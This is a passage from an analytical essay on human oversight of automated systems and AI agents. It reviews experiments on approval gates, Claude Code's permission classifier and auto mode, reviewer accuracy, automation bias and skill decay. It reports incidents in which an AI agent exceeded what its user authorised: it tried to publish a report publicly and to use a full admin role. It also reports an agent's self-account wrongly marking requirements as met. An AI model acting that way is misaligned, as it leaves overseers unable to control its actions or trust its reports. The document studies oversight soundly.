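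It takes longer still to regain situation awareness, which means understanding what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Lu, Happee and de Winter estimate that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to do so. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment in which some drivers kept control throughout, while others took it back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Those who took back control needed at least eight seconds to anticipate hazards as well as those who had kept it.

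These studies used different tasks, so subtracting one result from another would be unsound. Together they suggest that a person can take the controls several seconds before she understands what she is controlling. A log that recorded only her first action would show a prompt intervention, even if she acted before she understood the system.

Nearly all the driving experiments took place in simulators, and none in a control room. A grid engineer on shift is probably more attentive than a driver reading a phone, but she has to understand a whole network rather than a stretch of road. The figures are better evidence for the order of these times than for exactly how long each would be in another job. They are not evidence that an engineer could make sense of an unfamiliar fault in two seconds.

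She could, however, press a button within two seconds if an alarm told her to. Whether that would amount to control depends on what she can see for herself. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this split-second reaction as a real decision and regard the overseer as self-controlled for acting on it. But that overseer has seen the danger directly. An engineer who cancels an action because of an alarm, without seeing the fault, is relying on whatever triggered the alarm. The alarm could just as well cancel the action automatically, so the human decision that matters is when it should sound.

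### What remains when people cannot check each action

People can still decide in advance by setting a rule. They can take months to write it, and it then applies to any number of actions. Grids and markets already depend on automatic limits of this kind. The rule has to be precise enough for a machine to enforce. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that telling an AI agent to "handle my travel" sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether it may buy a nonrefundable ticket. The paper recommends turning such instructions into named resources, permitted operations, limits on value and time, and a list of actions that need approval.

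Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a story from the Falklands War to illustrate the objection that rules miss unforeseen cases. In the story, a British ship-defence system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because the type was French, although Argentina had fired it. They cite no source, so the story is safer to treat as an illustration than as history. The reason behind the rule was to shoot down enemy missiles, and the rule failed when an enemy used an ally's weapon. The dialysis clinic in the old warehouse is the same kind of case.

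People who write rules can avoid some of these failures by tying a rule to facts that the system keeps up to date, or by narrowing the conditions in which the system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Some surprises will remain, but a human reviewer would be unlikely to recognise them in a two-second emergency either. The objection is therefore strongest where a person would have had time to notice the surprise, and in those cases the rule can require the system to wait for a person to decide.

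In the storm example, six reviewers can use their remaining capacity to check a random sample of 240 adjustments per hour. They do this after the adjustments have taken effect, so there is no deadline. If one adjustment in a hundred is faulty and reviewers recognise every fault they see, they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one in the first hour, and can then correct the rule that caused it. If only one in ten thousand is faulty, they will find one every 42 hours on average, in which time about 50 faulty adjustments will have taken effect. Sampling can expose a bad rule, but it offers almost no protection against a single disastrous action, which has a 98% chance of escaping review.

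Reviewers do better when something directs them to the doubtful cases than when they check a random sample. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The machine acts if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, the method made decisions more accurate. But if the chosen probability is 95%, the right answer may be missing from up to one set in twenty. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the ones used to calibrate the method, so it is least reliable in unforeseen cases.

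People can also hold only irreversible actions for review. If 1% of the 12,000 adjustments are irreversible, the six reviewers have 120 an hour to check and can spend three minutes on each, twice what a proper check requires. Zhu and Cai see a similar advantage for AI agents, because an operator who sees every step may miss the one consequential step among hundreds. They use examples from a research platform and from laboratory equipment to suggest that human involvement is often most valuable at decision boundaries and anomalies. They add that these examples do not show where the threshold should lie, especially when operators supervise many agents at once. The agent also has to ask before it acts, because asking after an irreversible action is "notification rather than control".

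This arrangement works only if the system can recognise an irreversible action and the action can wait. Disconnecting the clinic meets neither condition, because the software classifies the clinic as a warehouse and has a fifth of a second to act. Only the people who wrote the list or were responsible for updating it could have protected the clinic.

Stopping the whole system is easier for the person in charge, who only has to recognise that something is wrong, not which of thousands of actions caused it. But it still takes time. If the software makes 12,000 adjustments an hour and an engineer needs eight seconds to realise that it is misbehaving, it will make about 27 more before she reaches for the switch. Stopping the software does not undo those adjustments, and it helps only if the country can still withdraw the software without causing a blackout. If it cannot, the stop button still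 works, but she would be right to hesitate before using it.

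## Experiments on people who approve machine actions

Reviewers miss some of the faulty adjustments they look at, contrary to the assumption in the storm calculations. To measure how often people miss errors, several research teams have planted bad actions or bad advice among good ones and recorded what people accepted.

The largest test of an approval gate used Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software for its user. In manual mode the agent asks permission before it runs a command, so the user is in the loop. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly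 dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

143 testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve the command they were shown. An automated classifier, a program that decides whether to allow or block each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

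Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two percentages compare different people. The fall looks like approval fatigue, but the testers who had answered 50 requests before theirs may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Testers may also have relaxed because 50 harmless requests are evidence that the next one will be harmless too, just as Aghion and Tirole's principal checks a good agent less.

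Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in place of manual approval. It also built the classifier, so the planted commands may resemble the ones the classifier was designed to catch. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than developers would be with their own files, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

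Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate from this experiment, for either the testers or the classifier. That rate matters because a gate that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of requests, most of which are presumably for harmless commands, so the testers' 13.6% may be only modestly above people's usual refusal rate.

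### What the person added to the classifier

Anthropic also compared the classifier's decisions with the testers' case by case. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
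| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when both gates let it through, the gates together stop 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about one extra catch per 175 sessions, even though every session contained a dangerous command.

Testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If the two gates had made their mistakes independently, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, in line with their overall rate of 13.6%, and the gates together would have stopped 90.5% of dangerous commands. Six is a small number, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference if each command counts as a separate trial. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If there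 were only a few, one that almost everybody missed could account for much of the overlap in mistakes.

Because of this overlap, a reviewer's overall catch rate is a poor guide to what she adds to an automatic check. She helps only when she refuses a command that the check missed. If the testers' 143 refusals had covered all 116 commands that the classifier missed, the total would have reached 100%. If all 143 had fallen on commands that the classifier already blocked, they would have added nothing.

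One likely reason for the overlap is that both gates judged only the text of the command. Deleting a whole database looks dangerous to both a person and a classifier, while copying a file to a familiar-looking address may look routine to both. A developer working on her own project might know something that isn't in the command, such as that a folder holds the only copy of last year's accounts. Her mistakes would overlap less with the classifier's, so the experiment may understate what a knowledgeable reviewer would contribute.

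In another respect it may overstate the contribution, because no classifier screened the commands before the testers saw them. A reviewer working behind a classifier would see dangerous commands even more rarely, and would know that the classifier had already checked each request.

Once an attacker finds commands that the classifier allows, only the person reviewing them can stop the attack, and in this experiment people stopped about one such command in twenty. Improving the classifier helped more. Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, and that after changes the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%, a drop of about two-fifths, although these attacks were not the same as the commands planted in the experiment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

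### More information and more time

Reviewers may look at a permission request for only a few seconds before answering it. They might make better decisions with a clearer account of what the machine has done, or with time to investigate.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested clearer accounts of an agent's actions. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows a record of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

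In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once using the ordinary record. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

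The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. But each format was tested on different tasks, and people took about a third longer with the checklist than with the others, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

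For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist and tested it on 12 new people. Each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display, and half the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct (77.1%) using the new display and 35 (72.9%) using the ordinary record. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the ordinary record. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly firmer.

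The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display produced two more correct judgements only because nobody rejected a correct answer with it, whereas two people did with the old one.

This is partly because the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to false confidence. The new display made the agent's account easier to read but did not check it independently. Similarly, a tidier screen in the grid's control room would still have shown the dialysis clinic as a warehouse.

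Having time to investigate did not solve the problem either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct piece of code, one faulty piece that failed the supplied checks, and one faulty piece that passed them. Participants could read and change the code, run their own tests and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions.

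The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. This doesn't show that forcing people to take longer would help, since finding and repairing a fault takes time.

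In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks before approving the code. In 23 of those, the only extra step was a generic one, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

One task shows why a general check was not enough. The agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The code still passed the supplied example and a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and a refund of the same amount would have exposed the fault, because the balance should then have been zero, but the reviewer had to think of refunds to try this.

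An audit that counted checks would have recorded extra scrutiny in 92% of these cases, although participants fixed only 39% of the defects. Participants had the code, the requirements and the power to change the outcome, so they met most of the conditions for meaningful oversight. Skill was the condition that varied. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports the view that oversight depends on who is reviewing. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

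### Advice about aircraft, jobs and loans

Psychologists were studying automation bias long before AI agents existed. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka described people using automated output instead of looking for information themselves, and in 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published *Does automation bias decision-making?* Researchers have since distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice from a machine, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

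Much of the later evidence came from small American samples, and few experiments used military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) therefore surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

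People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them better judges of when to rely on it. The differences are modest, and their statistical model explains very little of the variation in who changed their answer.

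Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice from a source that might be better at it. Participants also deferred to human advice. When the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, they changed their answers more often for the human analyst than for the AI.

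Reviewers can also disagree with a machine often and still fail to correct it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either fair or biased. The Commission emphasized different findings in its two summaries of the study. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), the overseers largely ignored the advice. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), they were equally likely to follow advice from a system programmed for fairness and from one that was not.

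Both statements can be true. If a bank employee overrides four in ten recommendations from the fair system and four in ten from the biased one, she often acts independently but shows no ability to tell the systems apart. The result then depends on whether her own judgement is fairer than the software's. According to the later summary, the fair system reduced but did not eliminate gender bias, which suggests that some of the remaining bias came from the people.

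An experimenter can test whether a person really scrutinizes proposals by comparing how often she refuses bad ones with how often she refuses good ones. Her overall refusal rate is not enough to show this, even if she refuses often or approves everything.

### When reviewers did better

The programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their three solutions had performed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the programmers made extra checks about as often in both rounds, in about 92% and 91% of cases, but recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second.

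Feedback is a plausible cause, but practice may have helped too. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Control-room engineers may not get such a warning, because they may never find out that they approved a bad action, especially if it did no visible harm.

Visible failures also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to design around yet. It is consistent with the pattern among Anthropic's testers, who refused the fewest dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones.

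Military training may help as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone who looked carefully could see the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%.

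The cadets also changed their answers more often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of cases) than when it described the adviser as still undergoing tests (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public, who changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases, respectively.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, more of them had studied science or engineering, and they took the survey in 2025, three years later. They also identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but these adjustments cannot account for every difference between people who choose a military academy and people who don't.

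The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that the cadets' caution made them no more likely to accept good advice. That figure is doubtful because the total number of trials behind it almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which participants received AI advice. It therefore seems to include people who rejected no advice because their first answer was already correct and they kept it.

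### What a laboratory task leaves out

All these experiments contained far more errors than a working system should. Half the answers in Microsoft's final study were wrong, and a third of the programmers' tasks had a silent defect. Even Anthropic's testers each met a dangerous command within one session, while an engineer on a well-run grid might go months without seeing one. If long runs of harmless requests reduce attention, she may do worse than the testers. But she also has years of training and knows that a mistake could leave a city without power, so she may do better. None of these studies can show which effect is stronger.

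Claude Code also waited for the tester to answer before doing anything, and the programmers decided for themselves when a task was finished. Commanders and control-room staff often have to decide while events continue, and refusing may itself be dangerous. The experiments measure whether people recognise a bad action when refusing it has almost no consequences for them.

Each participant worked alone, whereas a minister has advisers and a commander has staff and standing orders. Colleagues may notice what one person misses, or each may assume that somebody else has checked. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's procedures can also tell personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from an individual's bias. They suggest studying this with experiments on teams.

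Researchers were able to score the answers only because they already knew which commands were dangerous and which aircraft were hostile. They could plant a false figure in a minister's briefing and record whether she noticed it, but they could not score some of her decisions, such as whether homes or factories should lose power first, because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about them.

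The proposals in these studies were also fixed before the reviewer saw them, so the results leave out any effect a veto has on what officials propose.

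## Approval records from systems in use

Outside an experiment, an organisation that wants to know how well its staff review a machine's proposals usually has only a log of who approved what. The approval rate is the easiest figure to take from such a log, but it is very weak evidence of how well staff review the proposals.

Suppose a system submits 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and two reviewers each check all 10,000 and approve 97%. The careful reviewer refuses 90 of the harmful requests and, out of caution, 210 safe ones. The careless reviewer refuses three harmful requests and 297 safe ones, about what she would do if she refused 3% of all requests at random.

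| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful requests refused | 90 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Safe requests refused | 210 of 9,900 | 297 of 9,900 |
| Harmful share of refusals | 30% | 1% |
| Harmful requests approved | 10 | 97 |

To tell the two reviewers apart, an auditor has to establish which requests were harmful. Starting with the refusals takes the least work. An auditor who re-examines 30 refusals by each reviewer can expect to find nine harmful requests among the careful reviewer's and probably none among the careless one's. Thirty approvals from each would be nearly useless, because neither set would usually contain a harmful request. The auditor would need about 1,000 approvals from each to expect one harmful request from the careful reviewer and ten from the careless one. But an audit of refusals alone can be misleading, because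 a reviewer who refused only the three most blatantly harmful requests and approved everything else would appear to have made no mistakes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors in real work, as the experimenters did in their studies. Out of 20 planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 18 and the careless one probably one or none. The paper also lists indirect signs of failing attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the actions become more complex. These signs are weaker evidence, because a reviewer may have become faster by learning where to look. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that her employer logs her time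 can leave a request open without reading it.

### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. If Anthropic measured both the same way, the share of prompts that users refuse has more than halved, possibly because users became less careful or because the agent improved.

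Anthropic's own classifier would approve nearly 99% of the requests in the example, more than the careless reviewer, while catching almost as many harmful ones as the careful reviewer. In tests that the earlier post describes, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. At those rates, it would stop 83 of the 100 harmful requests in the example and about 40 of the safe ones.

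Claude Code also sometimes presents a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic says users examine plans more closely than individual commands. If so, people may judge a few large decisions better than many small ones, and an institution could keep more practical authority by asking its officials to approve fewer, larger decisions.

The two rejection rates rule out the idea that users approve whatever appears on the screen. They don't show that users judge plans better than commands, because plans may need changing more often. Suppose a user rejects 90% of faulty proposals and 2% of sound ones, whether they are commands or plans. If 1% of commands are faulty, she will reject about 3% of all commands. If 42% of plans are faulty, she will reject about 39% of all plans. The same level of attention would therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

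Rejecting a plan can also mean something different from refusing a command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. It found that developers set limits before the agent starts, work out the plan with it, watch it run and review the result. When a developer plans with the agent, rejecting a plan may be part of drafting it. She may have changed her mind about what she wants, or prefer another of several sound designs. Such a rejection is still practical authority, since her preferences shape what the agent does, but it is not evidence that she would notice a dangerous step.

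A good plan doesn't guarantee safe execution either. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Two incidents inside Anthropic show the risk of relying on the plan. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped both actions. In either case, a person could have approved a sensible plan, because the danger came from a fallback or a detail that arose later.

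To test the idea fairly, researchers could plant the same fault in a plan for some users and in a command for others, then count how many in each group caught it. Anthropic has published no such comparison. Until someone makes one, the main argument for asking people to make a few large decisions is that they have more time for each.

### Users who turn the prompts off

The 97% covers only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. These figures measure different things, since someone who clicked once counts towards the 62% but may still answer prompts every day.

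By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had also written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. Frequent approval requests may therefore lead people to remove the check, not just pay less attention to it. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted automated review because tired engineers were starting to bypass the checks entirely.

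From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans used this kind of review, called auto mode, by default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. Users can switch back, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

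The default user has thus moved from approving each action to supervising while a machine applies pre-set rules. Anthropic wrote the standard rules, though users and their employers can add to them. A company exercises authority in advance if it reads the rules and adapts them to its own systems, but if it never opens the settings, it leaves most of that authority with its supplier, even though it can still change the rules.

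Anthropic's best evidence on outcomes comes from sessions between May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

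These figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the monitoring flagged one in 100 manual sessions but three in 100 auto mode sessions, about 6.3 sessions per 10,000 would be seriously harmful under manual approval and 7.2 under auto mode, which would reverse the result. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic conceded in an earlier post that auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully, so the comparison is with typical reviewers, not the most careful ones.

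### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action can still watch and intervene. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which predates the change of default, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

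Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they oversee the agent. A beginner approves every step and so has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This fits the figures better than the idea that users stop paying attention, because interruptions would then probably fall too.

There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and beginners approved each action partly because the product's settings at the time required it. The study also covered only people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, so the figures may reflect differences between users as well as the effect of experience.

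Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than correcting a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. An interruption can also come too late, since someone who checks after half an hour may find that the agent has already done something that can't be undone. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

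The same study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, which is encouraging for proposals to hold just those actions for a person to approve. But people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to predict. Claude made these classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures are probably too high.

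Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The argument is still sound but limited, because an interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't include the errors that nobody noticed.

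### When hotline workers overrode wrong scores

A software fault in a child-welfare office produced a record of how people respond to mistaken advice. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

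Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done. The data contained 11,802 reports, including some from before the tool was introduced.

The workers sometimes overrode the tool. They investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given the label by mistake, although they had to go to a supervisor to drop one. They corrected scores that were too low much more often. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others.

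They did take the tool into account. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but they chose different ones. Among cases that the corrected model would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

Later decisions by other staff support the workers' choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers went on to offer the family services more than half the time when the score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the time in the other cases. The workers may have acted on something alarming they heard on the call without suspecting that the score was wrong, but they would still be a useful check.

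The result is weaker for families whom the tool wrongly marked as high risk. Workers dropped 43% of the cases that should not have been mandatory, only nine percentage points more than the 34% they dropped among all cases labelled mandatory. More than half of the families with a mistaken label still faced an investigation. The need for a supervisor's approval and the fear of leaving a child in danger probably contributed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who made the opposite kind of correction. The judges tended to discount mistakenly high sentencing recommendations, but for violent offences they were more likely to accept mistakenly low ones.

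Researchers couldn't ethically have shown workers false scores about real children, so this accident provides evidence that an experiment could not. But De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions others had already made, so they could not vary one condition at a time. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model should have produced, and even that intended score could be inaccurate for a given family.

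They point to several likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call and could open the original records, which gave them information that didn't depend on the faulty calculation. They also had time to look, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw the same command as the classifier and shared many of its blind spots. The hotline is good evidence that human review can work when the reviewer has independent information, but it doesn't show how well a person can judge an approval prompt in a few seconds.

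### What banks report

Most British financial firms that use AI agents say the agents advise a person who then decides, much as the hotline's scores did. The latest figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

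According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported that 2% of AI uses in the previous survey, in 2024, involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms. A single firm may have hundreds of uses, so the two numbers do not show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) put the share of uses with at least some automated decision-making at 55%. That figure covers AI of every kind, including older models that score loans or detect fraud, so it is compatible with a cautious approach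 to agents.

The 2026 findings show who formally decides, but not how often bank staff reject an agent's recommendation or whether they reject the right ones. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that people in the industry had warned the Bank of England about human-in-the-loop control. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the regulator called for meaningful human oversight rather than box-ticking, and found that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who could challenge it or where to send concerns.

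The power to withdraw is also doubtful. Lewis Silkin reports that firms classified many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, and that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for important systems bought from outside. Unlike the hotline workers, a bank employee who wants to challenge an agent may therefore have no independent information to use.

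### Losing the skill to check

A bank's new recruits may also lack the hotline workers' advantage of having done the job without the machine. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who joined the hotline after the tool arrived would correct it as well as longer-serving staff did, but they cannot tell from their data.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had raised the same concern about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves operators to watch a process and take over when it fails. Watching gives them little practice at running the process, and they get even less as the automation improves. Yet the failures that need them are likely to be the unusual ones, which demand the most skill. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, which later operators would never do.

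Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". On their account, a person who supervises an agent does less of the work that builds judgement, such as looking for evidence and comparing explanations. Developers become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review, and beginners may never acquire the expertise. They answer the view that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to track as they happen.

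The position paper relies on uneven evidence: developers' own accounts, research on older kinds of automation, and early findings about brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible but does not measure how much worse a particular group of supervisors became at catching errors. In Anthropic's February data, heavy users interrupted more often, which suggests that they stayed engaged over a few months, but their skills could still decay over several years.

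Medicine offers more direct field evidence. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found such growths in a smaller share of examinations after its introduction than before. Bainbridge's argument implies such a decline in experienced people who have come to rely on a machine.

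However, the study was observational. The earlier and later patients were different people, and the study included no similar clinics that had never adopted AI, so the researchers could not rule out the effects of other changes over the same months, such as a heavier workload. The comparison measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes. These abilities probably overlap, but a doctor might become slower to find growths unaided and still recognise a false alarm from the software. The study also did not establish whether the lost performance would return with practice.

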